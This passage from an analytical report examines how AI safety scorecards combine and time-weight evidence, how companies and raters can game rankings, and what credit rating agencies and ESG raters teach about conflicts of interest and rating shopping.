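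SaferAI limits this by giving "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". Firm promises can also have legal consequences. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Narrowing the scope replaced a bias towards companies that publish a lot with one towards companies that promise a lot, which is an improvement only if somebody holds companies to their promises.

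### Manipulation by the rater

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report shows that the organisation that produces a ranking can manipulate it too. The report ranked about 190 economies on how easy their regulations made it to run a company. It covered only the largest business city in most countries, so a government could improve its country's rank by simplifying the measured procedures there, without helping businesses elsewhere.

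The more serious problem emerged in September 2021, when WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that Bank staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders. China was about to fall from 78th place to 85th. Staff first considered changing the method, for example by combining China's data with Hong Kong's. They eventually altered data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, which kept China in 78th place. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when the data were changed, disagreed with the findings about her role. The Bank stopped publishing the ranking that month.

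Changes in only three areas moved a country seven places, because many countries had similar scores. Scores for AI companies are also close, so a rater's staff could change a company's rank with a few small edits. Outsiders could notice an unjustified change in SaferAI's scores, because SaferAI publishes its reasons, but not in the grades from FLI's reviewers, which are confidential.

### Comparing the remedies

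A fixed list of tests stops companies from choosing the ones that suit them, but it also lets them train for those tests. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that this is weak evidence about the Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by an AI model. But many safety benchmarks are also fixed sets, so the result is a useful warning for safety scorecards.

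Registration means a company states in advance which version of a model it will test, how many times, and what result would count as a failure. This makes it harder to drop a bad result or change a threshold afterwards. It doesn't stop a company from running the test privately first and registering only if it likes the result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for organising published test results, describes registration and audit records as useful additions, but the systems it would link to do not exist yet.

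Reporting every run removes the advantage of picking the best one. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish all scores permanently, including those of private versions, and limit each company to about three versions at a time. The limit alone would not be enough, since picking the best of three still raises a score by 0.85 standard deviations on average. But companies might test less if every bad result became public. A compromise would be to publish all formal tests of a release candidate, identify the exact version tested, and disclose at least how many informal tests were run.

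Letting outsiders choose the tests helps only if a company has few attempts. Users wrote the prompts on Chatbot Arena, but companies could still choose among versions of their own models.

Hiding some indicators or weights makes them harder to prepare for, but Ball warns that it could also make the results harder to compare, because companies with different beliefs about how the score works will inflate different things by different amounts. Choosing weights at random doesn't help either if companies care only about their expected score, because they will inflate their results just as much and the scores will be less accurate. Scorecard makers could instead publish the subjects and weights of their tests but keep the questions secret, so that companies have to improve across the whole subject to do well.

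Tests therefore work best when the list of subjects is fixed, the questions are secret, outsiders run them on the released model, and every attempt is recorded. Secrecy doesn't suit the grading of written policies, because companies need to see what a good policy should contain. For policies, it is more useful to lower their weight in the ranking and check companies' conduct.

The table below gives the cheapest way to gain under each rule.

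| Rule | Cheapest way to gain | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Improve the easiest domain and neglect the hardest | A cap, or less weight on easily inflated indicators |
| Geometric mean | Make a small improvement in a domain with a score near zero | Strong evidence for the lowest scores |
| Minimum | Raise the weakest domain to the level of the next weakest, then stop | Outside tests in every domain |
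| Gate | Do just enough to pass | A standard that is meaningful in itself |
| Penalty for misconduct | Keep incidents out of public view | Court records, journalists and protected whistleblowers |
| Best result, or credit for any favourable evidence | Run more tests or publish more documents | A record of every attempt |
| Average of published results | Withhold anything below the average | A fixed list, with zero for missing results |
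| Count of yes answers | Write a short statement for each missing point | Stricter indicators and checks on accuracy |
| Majority vote among sources | Deny problems and add a friendly source | Not counting the company or its dependants as voters |
| Average of reviewers' grades | Persuade one reviewer to be very generous | A trimmed mean, with the same reviewers for every company |
| Letter grades | Find a few easy points just below a boundary | Publishing the exact score |

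## Combining evidence over time

Evidence about a company also comes from different dates. A company may have made a promise two years ago, dropped it last year and had an accident last month. Its score depends on how much each of these events still counts.

### Five rules and one record

Suppose a company pledges to pause development if its models become too dangerous, and graders score the pledge at 80 out of 100. Six months later it quietly deletes the pledge, which graders score at 30. After another six months, one of its models causes a serious incident, which they score at 10. The scorecard's cut-off comes six months after the incident, when the three pieces of evidence are 18, 12 and 6 months old.

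Graders could combine them in at least five ways:

- Latest evidence only: use the most recent item.
- Average over a window: give equal weight to everything from the last three years.
- Worst event in the window: use the lowest score from the last three years.
- Carry forward until contradicted: keep each finding, however old, until newer evidence on the same subject replaces it.
- Exponential decay: average everything, but give older evidence less weight.

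For exponential decay, an item with score sᵢ and age aᵢ gets a weight that halves every h months, where h is the half-life:

wᵢ = 2^(−aᵢ / h)

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

With a half-life of six months, the pledge has a weight of 1/8, the retraction 1/4 and the incident 1/2, which gives a score of 26.

The table also shows two later stages of the same record. In the first, the company makes a new pledge, again worth 80, the day before the cut-off. The second is a year later, after an outside audit halfway through the year found the company keeping its new pledge, a finding also worth 80. The carry-forward rule treats pledges and conduct as separate subjects with equal weight, so a new pledge replaces the retraction but not the incident.

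| Rule | After the incident | With a new pledge the day before the cut-off | A year later, after reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest evidence only | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Average over three years | 40 | 50 | 56 |
| Worst event in three years | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Carry forward until contradicted | 20 | 45 | 80 |
| Exponential decay, half-life of six months | 26 | 55 | 68 |

Using only the latest evidence rewards the last-minute pledge most, giving 70 points for one announcement. Exponential decay comes second, with 29 points. A competitor with a steady score of 52 would fall behind the company that made the pledge under both of these rules, but would stay ahead under the other three.

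Under the worst-event rule, the new pledge does not raise the company's score, but neither does the reform. The score would stay at 10 for another 18 months and then jump to 80 on the third anniversary of the incident, although nothing about the company had changed that day.

A longer half-life makes exponential decay less sensitive to late pledges, but also slower to reflect reform. With a half-life of 24 months, the late pledge adds only 14 points, and the reformed company gets 58 instead of 68. Another weakness is that a score does not fade if no new evidence arrives, because all the weights shrink in proportion. A company that made one pledge worth 80 and then fell silent would keep its 80 forever. Graders can fix this by adding a score of zero with a constant weight. If that weight is 1/4 and the half-life is six months, the pledge is worth 64 points when new, 40 after a year and 16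 after two years.

Carrying findings forward works best in this example, but only if graders notice the retraction. If they had missed it, the company would have scored 45 after the incident instead of 20. Its score under the other rules would have changed by at most five points. Graders who use this rule therefore need to reread every old commitment for each edition.

Different kinds of evidence probably need different rules. A written policy applies until the company changes it, so carrying it forward makes sense. A test result describes one model and should lose its weight when the company replaces that model. An incident should count until outside evidence shows that the company has fixed the cause. Graders could also withhold credit for a pledge until it has been in force for six months. That would remove the reward for a last-minute announcement, but sincere companies would also have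 to wait.

### Current ratings and stable ratings

Credit rating agencies, which grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay their debts, have long faced a similar choice. A point-in-time rating describes a borrower's risk today. A through-the-cycle rating leaves out changes the agency expects to be temporary, such as the effects of a short recession. The large agencies use through-the-cycle ratings, while banks tend to use point-in-time ratings for their own assessments.

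Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness*, set out the case for stable ratings. Investors don't want to trade after every small change. Some rules use ratings to limit what banks and funds may hold, so quick downgrades in a crisis could force them all to sell at once. Agencies also look unreliable if they reverse a decision within months. However, surveys show that most investors think agencies react too slowly. In a 1998 survey, 70% wanted ratings to reflect recent changes in risk even if these were likely to reverse within a year. Moody's heard the opposite when it consulted investors and others in 2002, and it kept its policy of stable ratings.

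Altman and Rijken examined Standard & Poor's ratings of 1,629 borrowers from 1981 to 2001 to find out what agencies do in practice. They built one model to predict default within a year and another to predict default only in the sixth year ahead. The first relied most on the market value of a company's shares relative to its debts, which changes quickly. The second gave more weight to measures that change more slowly, such as a company's size and accumulated profits. A model fitted to the agency's ratings resembled the second more closely, which suggests that the agency did filter out temporary changes.

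Altman and Rijken also simulated how agencies respond when long-term risk changes. Let r be the current rating and c the rating that the evidence now supports, both measured in notches (single steps on the rating scale). The rule that best matched the agency's behaviour was:

- if c and r are no more than 1.8 notches apart, keep r
- otherwise, new rating = r + f × (c − r), where f is 0.6 for upgrades and 0.7 for downgrades

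If a borrower's long-term quality fell by three notches, its rating would fall by only 2.1. The remaining gap of 0.9 notches is too small to trigger another change, so the rating would stay too high until the borrower's quality fell further.

The evidence is mixed on how much this reduces accuracy. The International Monetary Fund's working paper *Rating Through-the-Cycle* finds that through-the-cycle ratings are more stable at first, but prone to sudden large downgrades and worse at predicting defaults. In *Can rating agencies look through the cycle?*, Löffler estimated long-run trends in default risk from market data and found that ratings help identify them, so a stable rating can contain real information. In a later study, also titled *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, Kiff and Kisser (2018) still call it an open empirical question whether stability reduces accuracy.

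The case for stability is weaker for AI scorecards. Readers do not have to sell anything when a grade changes, and no known cycle would bring a company's safety practices back to normal. The agencies' rule would also be far too slow. If one step on the Future of Life Institute's letter scale is worth about a third of a grade point, a threshold of 1.8 steps is 0.6 points. No company's score changed by that much between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, so xAI would have kept its 1.17 and fourth place despite a fall of 0.52.

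A much smaller threshold could still be useful for letter grades. If a company had to cross a boundary by at least 0.05 points before its letter changed, OpenAI would have kept its C+ in 2026. The numerical score could change freely, so readers would lose no information.

### When the ruler changes

A company's score can also change because the scorecard has changed. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined. But of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, only nine are unchanged, while 36 modify, split or merge old ones and 55 are new. The set of companies also changed, and only nine appear in both editions.

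The published scores make it possible to separate some of these effects. The four companies that were new in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average 21.5 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.2, so their arrival explains about 8.5 points of the 17-point fall. Nine companies appear in both editions. Wan and colleagues give exact changes for eight of them, whose scores fell by an average of 5.75 points, and the score of the ninth, AI21 Labs, fell slightly. The remaining three points or so come from companies that left the index.

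Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but the changes varied widely. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while Writer gained 16 and IBM 31. Mistral and Anthropic had written their own reports in 2024 but left this to the researchers in 2025, which probably lowered their scores. Without those two and AI21 Labs, the average fall was less than one point.

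These figures still mix changes in disclosure with changes in the indicators, many of which became stricter, so the best evidence of a real decline is information that companies stopped disclosing. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Mistral lost the point for open model weights because the index now assessed a different model, Medium 3, whose weights are closed. Mistral did not withdraw the model it had released earlier.

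The previous year's rise had a similar problem. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 on the same 100 indicators, but in 2024 companies could submit their own reports instead of being scored on what researchers found. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which benefited readers, but they might not have become so much more open without the new procedure.

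Changes in rank are somewhat easier to interpret, because the same new indicators apply to every company. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to sixth in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. New indicators can still favour some companies over others, so even these changes are not a pure measure of the companies' behaviour.

### Linking two editions

The most reliable way to separate the two kinds of change is to score the new evidence twice, once with the old indicators and once with the new ones. For any company:

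total change = (new evidence on old indicators − old evidence on old indicators) + (new evidence on new indicators − new evidence on old indicators)

When a scorecard changes its indicators, a company's score can change because of the company, the new indicators, or both. Suppose a company scored 60 points last year. This year it would score 57 on the old indicators but scores 45 on the new ones. Of its 15-point fall, three points come from the company and 12 from the new indicators. If it scores 48 next year, graders can add the 12 points back and report a score of 60 on the old scale, which means the company has recovered. This assumes that the gap between the scales stays at 12, which becomes less safe to assume every year.

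An easier method is to compare only the indicators that both editions share, but there are just nine, too few for precise results. One changed answer moves a company's score on those nine by 11 points. If companies change their answers on 15% of indicators, and the nine are like a random sample of all 100, the estimated change for one company has a standard error of about 13 points. Averaging over nine companies reduces this to about four points at best.

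Makers of a scorecard can also link editions through companies that appear in both, as Wan and colleagues do. This removes the effect of companies joining or leaving, but not of new indicators. Linking through shared indicators as well is better, and would be practical if perhaps a third of the indicators stayed the same for several years. But companies learn to satisfy old indicators, so some of the measured progress may be gaming.

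The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept all 35 indicators from its winter edition and added only two, on major incidents and military use, so its editions are easier to compare than FMTI's. The new indicators are more likely to lower a grade than raise it, so xAI's F for current harms could partly reflect them, although OpenAI's grade in that category rose. FLI could have checked this by asking reviewers for a second grade that excluded the new indicators.

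### Scores rewritten after the fact

Rating organisations sometimes apply a new method to past years. This makes a series consistent, but it can replace the scores that people saw at the time. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared two copies of the 2011 to 2017 scores from Refinitiv, a large provider of ESG data. One copy was downloaded in September 2018 and the other in September 2020, after Refinitiv had announced a new method.

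The median overall score was 18% lower in the later copy of Refinitiv's company scores than in the earlier one, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the scores in the top tenth of one copy were also in the top tenth of the other. One reason was that Refinitiv had begun giving companies zero, instead of 0.5, on certain measures they did not report. It had also begun to take into account that some measures matter more in some industries than in others.

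In the original data, companies with better environmental and social scores did not have noticeably higher stock returns afterwards. In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year, but investors could not have earned this extra return by following the scores available at the time.

Berg and colleagues also found changes that Refinitiv had not announced. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, although only 6% of companies had changes in their underlying data. Berg and colleagues attribute most of the score changes to how Refinitiv combined the data. However, the scores are percentile ranks, so correcting one company's data can also change its peers' scores, which may explain some of the smaller changes.

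Berg and colleagues suggest that Refinitiv had a motive for rewriting the data, because investors pay for it and Refinitiv gains if its scores seem to predict returns. In the rewritten data, companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to get higher environmental and social scores for that year. This fits their explanation but does not prove intent, and the stricter treatment of missing data is defensible. According to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*, a Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the claim of unannounced changes.

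*Investigate The ESG Score Methodology* (2023) takes a more favourable view of recalculation, because it lets readers compare a company's scores over the years under one standard. The paper adds that recalculation can mislead readers if the provider does not disclose it. Both points apply to AI scorecards, so their makers should recalculate old scores when they change the method, and publish the recalculated scores next to the originals with a date and a reason for each change. This matters most for scorecards on websites, where a new score can overwrite the old one.

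### Commitments that weaken

Checking whether companies keep their promises also requires old versions of their policies. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, because reviewers found it the most detailed.

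FLI also credits OpenAI for calling for global institutions that could slow AI development when necessary. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all said they support the option of a pause, but only if several leading companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. A grader who looked only at the latest statements might see growing support for a pause. Comparing them with the earlier pledges would show that no company still promises to pause first.

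Whether this is a retreat or a sensible correction is partly a matter of judgement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The change in the texts is easy to verify, but a reader who thinks pausing alone would achieve little might not lower a company's grade for the change.

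Stelling and colleagues could follow such changes closely for SaferAI, because two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams will test its safeguards | xAI may give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement |
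| Google DeepMind | One danger threshold is AI that greatly speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The comparison is with "historical rates", without a figure |
| Google DeepMind | It will update its safety case (its argument that a model is safe) | It may do so if monitoring makes this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee the framework | An "appropriate governance function" does |

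These changes lowered both companies' scores on several criteria. Google DeepMind's new wording weakened its commitment to monitor whether its safeguards keep working, but its score of 75% on that criterion is still the highest of the twelve companies. A ranking based only on current texts can therefore put a company first on a criterion just after the company has weakened its commitment. xAI dropped the capability thresholds from its draft. Graders have to decide whether such a draft counts as a commitment, and if they give credit for it, they should also record what the company later removed.

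Stelling and colleagues caution that a weaker text does not prove that a company's practices are weaker. The company may have learned that its original promise was badly designed, or it may have changed only what it tells the public. They found that neither of the two revisions came with a clear justification, which makes it hard to tell which of these happened. Anthropic published extensive reasons when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Published reasons let outsiders judge the decision, so graders should credit them under transparency but still remove the points for the promise, which is gone either way.

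A harder question is whether a company that breaks a pledge should rank below one that never made it. Without a penalty, companies can collect credit for a promise for years and drop it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. But a penalty may discourage cautious companies from making promises at all. A reasonable compromise is to give both companies the same score for their current policies, but make the one that broke its pledge wait longer to get credit for any new pledge.

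Anthropic's February revision also came too late for SaferAI's assessment. If the new policy scored more than four points lower than the old one in one of SaferAI's four dimensions and the same in the others, Anthropic would lose its one-point lead over OpenAI. But the new policy might also have gained points elsewhere, so determining the new order would require rescoring all of it.

Cut-off dates can also affect which companies a scorecard covers. FLI chose its companies partly from a leaderboard of 11 April 2026, when DeepSeek had no model near the top. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition because of the company's continued investment, and DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after the selection date. If FLI had applied the April leaderboard more strictly, it would have dropped DeepSeek shortly before a release that might have changed the company's position.

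Companies can usually guess when a cut-off is coming. FLI sent out its survey 44 days before it stopped collecting evidence, which is enough time to write a new policy but not to show that it works. Keeping the exact date secret would make last-minute pledges harder to time, but would also make it harder for companies to fix gaps in good faith. It would be simpler to print the date of each commitment next to its score and mark those less than six months old.

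## What credit rating agencies teach about paid and conflicting ratings

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays a credit rating agency to grade them. Two or three agencies often grade the same bond and disagree, so banks and insurers need rules for which grade counts. Groups that publish AI safety scorecards also disagree, and some have ties to the companies they rate, but they have had far less time to deal with these problems.

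### From a grid to a committee vote

S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) describes the usual rating procedure. The borrower, called the issuer, requests a rating. Analysts first evaluate the issuer and meet its managers, who may give them nonpublic information. They then recommend a rating to a committee, which reviews it and votes. The agency tells the issuer the result, publishes it and keeps monitoring the issuer. S&P's scale runs from AAA down to D, for default, and investors and regulators generally treat BBB- and above as investment grade.

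Most of the analysis follows published rules. Under S&P Global Ratings' *Corporate Methodology* (2024), analysts grade a company's business and its finances from 1 to 6 and look up the combination in a grid. These are nine of its 36 cells, with provisional results in small letters:

| Business | Minimal financial risk | Intermediate | Highly leveraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | aaa/aa+ | a+/a | bbb-/bb+ |
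| Satisfactory | a/a- | bbb/bbb- | b+ |
| Vulnerable | bb- | bb-/b+ | b- |

Moving from the right-hand column to the left-hand one, from the weakest finances to the strongest, raises a company with an excellent business by nine notches, but one with a vulnerable business by only three. In a weighted average, both would rise by the same amount. The grid therefore limits how far healthy finances can offset a poor business. An earlier step is even stricter, because a company in a very high-risk industry gets the worst combined score for industry and country even if it operates in the safest country.

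Analysts then adjust the result for other factors. Suppose a company starts at "a". If its capital structure is very negative, the result falls two notches to "bbb+". A positive financial policy then lifts it one notch to "a-", but only if the company's management and governance are at least neutral. A severe shortage of ready cash caps the result at "b-". Finally, analysts can move the result by one notch after comparing the company with its peers.

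A committee decides the rating, and the calculation does not bind the agency. Moody's does not expect the result of its scorecard for national governments to always match the actual rating. S&P's committee consists of the primary analyst, a backup analyst, several other analysts and a chair (S&P Global Ratings, 2023). HR Ratings decides by absolute majority and forbids senior members to pressure the others.

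At the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reviewers use their judgment to choose grades, and staff then average them. Credit rating agencies apply their rules first, then use judgment to depart from the result. Outsiders can therefore estimate the rating a company would have received under the rules alone and ask why the agency disagreed.

### Which rating counts

Bank regulators use credit ratings to decide how much capital a bank needs to hold against a loan. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, an international standard, has a rule for each number of ratings:

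- With one rating, the bank uses it.
- With two, it uses the worse one.
- With three or more, it takes the two best and uses the worse of them.

American insurance regulators and the main corporate bond indexes use the lower rating when a bond has two and the middle rating when it has three.

Suppose Agency A rates a bond BBB- and Agency B rates it BB+, one notch below investment grade. The issuer is considering paying Agency C, which might give the bond a BBB or a BB.

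| Rule | A and B only | C gives BBB | C gives BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating | BB+ | BB+ | BB |
| Lower of two, middle of three | BB+ | BBB- | BB+ |
| Average | Halfway between BBB- and BB+ | BBB- | BB+ |
| Highest rating | BBB- | BBB | BBB- |

Under the middle-rating rule, C's rating can raise the bond to investment grade but cannot lower it. If only the lowest rating counts, C's rating can only hurt the bond. With an average, it could help or hurt. If the highest rating counts, the bond is already investment grade without C's rating.

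*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2012) studied how this works in practice. Almost all large US corporate bonds between 2000 and 2008 had ratings from both S&P and Moody's, and Fitch usually provided the third. About a quarter of new Fitch ratings improved the rating that counted. When S&P and Moody's rated bonds on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, those that Fitch placed above the line had yields about 0.41 percentage points lower than those it placed below. For an issuer borrowing $500 million, that difference is about $2 million a year. If C is equally likely to give a BBB or a BB, its rating is worth about $1 million a year to the issuer in the example.

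New Fitch ratings had no clear effect on yields away from that line. They also added little to default predictions based on the other two agencies' ratings. Bongaerts and colleagues concluded that issuers mainly wanted a third rating to satisfy rules, and that it gave investors little new information. They found some signs that Fitch was especially generous when its rating decided the outcome.

In a brochure, Fitch recommends using the middle of three ratings rather than the lower of two, partly because this "expands the investible universe". Fitch also argues that using the lower of two gives too much influence to one agency with an unusual view. This is a fair point, but Fitch has a lot to gain from a rule that makes a third rating valuable.

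Similar rules for combining ratings can have opposite effects when a bond has more than three. The Basel rule uses the second-best rating, while American insurance regulators switched in 2007 from the second-best to the second-worst. Suppose each agency independently has a 50% chance of rating a borderline bond investment grade. With three ratings, both rules use the middle one, so the bond counts as investment grade half the time. With five, it counts as investment grade 81% of the time under the Basel rule and 19% under the insurers' rule.

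The Basel Committee requires banks to use the same agencies consistently and forbids them to "cherry-pick" ratings. In July 2008, US bank regulators proposed a stricter rule that would count only the lowest of all the ratings.

### Publishing only the best rating

Issuers can also ask several agencies for private opinions and publish only the most favorable one, which is called rating shopping. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) showed that this inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest and right on average.

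The gain from picking the better rating depends on how much the ratings vary, as it does when picking the best of several test results. If two agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ, the better of their ratings is on average 0.56σ too high. That is 0.14 notches if σ is a quarter of a notch, as it might be for a simple bond, and 1.1 notches for a complex security with a σ of two notches.

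In the model, issuers of simple assets publish both ratings, because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. Once an asset is complex enough, its issuer profits more by hiding the lower rating. Issuers may then prefer to make their assets even more complex, so that ratings vary more. More competition between agencies makes this rating inflation worse, because issuers have more ratings to choose from. Investors are misled if they do not realise that assets have become more complex.

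This fits some of what happened before the 2008 financial crisis. Sales of one type of collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security built from a pool of other debts, rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. Skreta and Veldkamp cite Mason and Rosner's finding that complex CDOs defaulted significantly more often than simple corporate bonds with the same ratings. But they concede that the agencies may just have had bad luck that affected many securities at once.

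Another explanation is that agencies inflated their own ratings to please issuers. In 2013, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang reported that AAA-rated CDO securities with two published ratings were riskier than those with one. If shopping had been the main problem, the securities with two ratings should have been safer, because their issuers had not hidden the second. The researchers also found that agencies adjusted ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

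Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) modeled both problems together in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, two agencies can serve investors worse than one because issuers can shop between them, and agencies are more likely to understate risk in booms than in recessions. They recommend making issuers pay before the agency proposes a rating, and publishing every rating an agency produces. With an upfront fee, the agency earns the same whether or not the issuer likes the result, and publication stops the issuer from hiding a bad rating.

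The evidence for shopping is weaker for ordinary corporate bonds. Two studies from the 1990s that Bongaerts and colleagues cite found no evidence of it, and their own study found only suggestive evidence around the investment-grade boundary. Since both S&P and Moody's rate nearly all large issues, issuers have little opportunity to hide a rating.

### Who should pay for a rating

Investors, rather than issuers, could pay for ratings, but that creates other problems. According to S&P's guide, critics worry that investors may also try to influence ratings, and that small investors may be unable to see the ratings. The guide also says that agencies paid by subscribers may have less access to managers. S&P earns its money from issuers, so it has an interest in making this argument. However, Skreta and Veldkamp, who expect investor-paid ratings to be less biased, also see a serious drawback. If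 investors can benefit from ratings that others bought, too few may pay and the market for ratings could collapse.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, give a different reason for letting companies pay. In their model, a company's output is:

X = A + θ

A is the effort of an insider, such as a founder who owns shares, and θ is everything else that affects the company's value. Investors can already predict A from the insider's incentives, so they will pay only to learn about θ. The insider may have to sell shares before the output is known, and so wants a rating that also reflects A, so that extra effort raises the share price. A rater paid by investors therefore measures only θ, while one paid by the company combines A and θ.

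The combined rating is less informative about the company's value, but it makes the insider work harder. The argument therefore supports company-paid ratings as a way to motivate insiders, not as the best source of information. Chaigneau and Sahuguet extend this argument to credit ratings, where issuer-paid ratings make the terms of new borrowing depend on what managers do. Their main model leaves out the pressure to inflate ratings, so it cannot show whether the extra effort outweighs the risk of inflated ratings.

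The same difference could arise with AI. A developer that paid for a safety rating would want credit for work it can do, such as improving its safeguards, while a hospital choosing a model would care mainly about how likely the model is to cause harm, however hard its developer had worked.

The dispute over payment has returned in private credit, meaning debt that does not trade on public markets. *The Rating Reforms Needed to Tackle Private Credit's Vulnerabilities* (Segram, 2026) cites research suggesting that privately rated bonds get into trouble twice as often as public bonds with the same grade.

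### What regulators changed

After the crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased supervision of the agencies and required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. When fewer rules depend on ratings, issuers have less reason to buy one just to meet a regulatory threshold.

The Basel Committee's standard requires agencies to disclose their conflicts of interest, including payments from rated companies for other services. They should also disclose when a single client provides at least 10% of their annual revenue. An agency must also disclose if it gave an issuer a preliminary indication of its rating before being hired, which makes ratings shopping easier to spot. Agencies must not use unsolicited ratings to pressure companies into paying for a rating.

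S&P Global Ratings says it separates its sales staff from its analysts, periodically rotates the analysts assigned to each issuer, and does not base analysts' pay on the ratings they give. These measures reduce the pressure on individual analysts, but the issuer still chooses and pays the agency.

The European Union has also regulated ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, on which raters disagree far more than on credit. Its regulation, adopted in 2024, applies from 2 July 2026. Providers must get authorisation from the EU's securities regulator, disclose their methods, and keep rating separate from certain other business, such as consulting. A provider that combines the three subjects into one rating must also disclose their weights. The four AI scorecards already publish their domain weights, so the separation from consulting would be the more demanding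 requirement.

### Ties between AI companies and their raters

Most AI safety scorecards resemble unsolicited credit ratings, because companies neither request them nor pay for them. A company cannot stop FLI or SaferAI from publishing a bad grade, but it can choose which scorecards to answer and which to quote. Google DeepMind, for example, could quote its second place in AI Lab Watch's table and leave out its fifth place in SaferAI's. The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to allowing ratings shopping, because a company that declines to submit a report may get no score.

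Unsolicited credit ratings of industrial companies tend to be lower than solicited ones. According to Bongaerts and colleagues' summary of the research, this is mainly because companies that receive a good rating for free have no reason to buy another. There is also some evidence, mostly about financial companies, that agencies gave low unsolicited ratings to win customers. The makers of an AI scorecard would face the same temptation if they sold advice to the companies they graded.

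A related problem is that SaferAI helped G42 with its safety framework and then rated it, placing it third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help in one sentence, without mentioning payment or how much SaferAI contributed.

Even honest graders could favour G42, because the people at SaferAI who helped write its framework may have recommended the practices that their colleagues' criteria reward. The framework may be better as a result, but G42 had help that its competitors did not. G42's best score is 38% for risk governance, second only to Anthropic's. If it had received the median governance score of 20%, its average would have been 19.75% and it would have come fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

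This does not show that G42's score is too high. Readers can check the score against SaferAI's published reasons, but with disclosure alone they have to do that work themselves. SaferAI could ask outside researchers to score G42's framework, or show G42's score without a rank. It could also publish the kind of information the Basel Committee expects from credit rating agencies, including any payment for other services.

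### Paying for audits of AI companies

AI companies may soon pay for much more of the scrutiny they receive. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments make AI companies buy regulatory services from competing private regulators under government supervision. It uses the role of credit rating agencies in the 2008 crisis as an example of how such arrangements can fail.

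Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a plan for independent auditors with access to companies' confidential information. Auditors would check safety and security claims, and would examine whole companies as well as individual models. That includes models a company uses only internally, which scorecards have trouble assessing. The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide:

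- AAL-1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers near the frontier.
- AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information and relies less on companies' own statements. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

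Scorecards could use these levels to describe how strong their evidence is. Graders could reasonably give a claim more weight if an auditor had checked it at AAL-2 than if it appeared only in a company's own report. They would still need to check what the audit covered, because even a thorough audit of information security provides little evidence about how a model behaves.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period when they move to or from a job in the industry, to protect their independence. They propose standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. They also want an oversight body with the power to withdraw auditors' accreditation, and they want audit findings to expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

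These safeguards are stronger than disclosure alone, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor could still pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues accept that other ways of paying auditors need urgent study. A regulator could, for example, assign the auditor and collect the fee in advance. The people behind the plan also have interests of their own, since they include staff of organisations that already assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and two of the researchers behind SaferAI's ratings.

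Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits of the companies they buy AI from. This would encourage companies to accept audits. But if a contract depended on passing one, the pass mark would work like the investment-grade line, and a company that failed would have a strong reason to hire another auditor. Counting only the lowest result from a company's completed audits would remove that incentive, as long as the company couldn't hide any of them. But it would also discourage companies from getting extra audits, so a government might do better to require a fixed number and choose the auditors itself.

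### Checking ratings against outcomes

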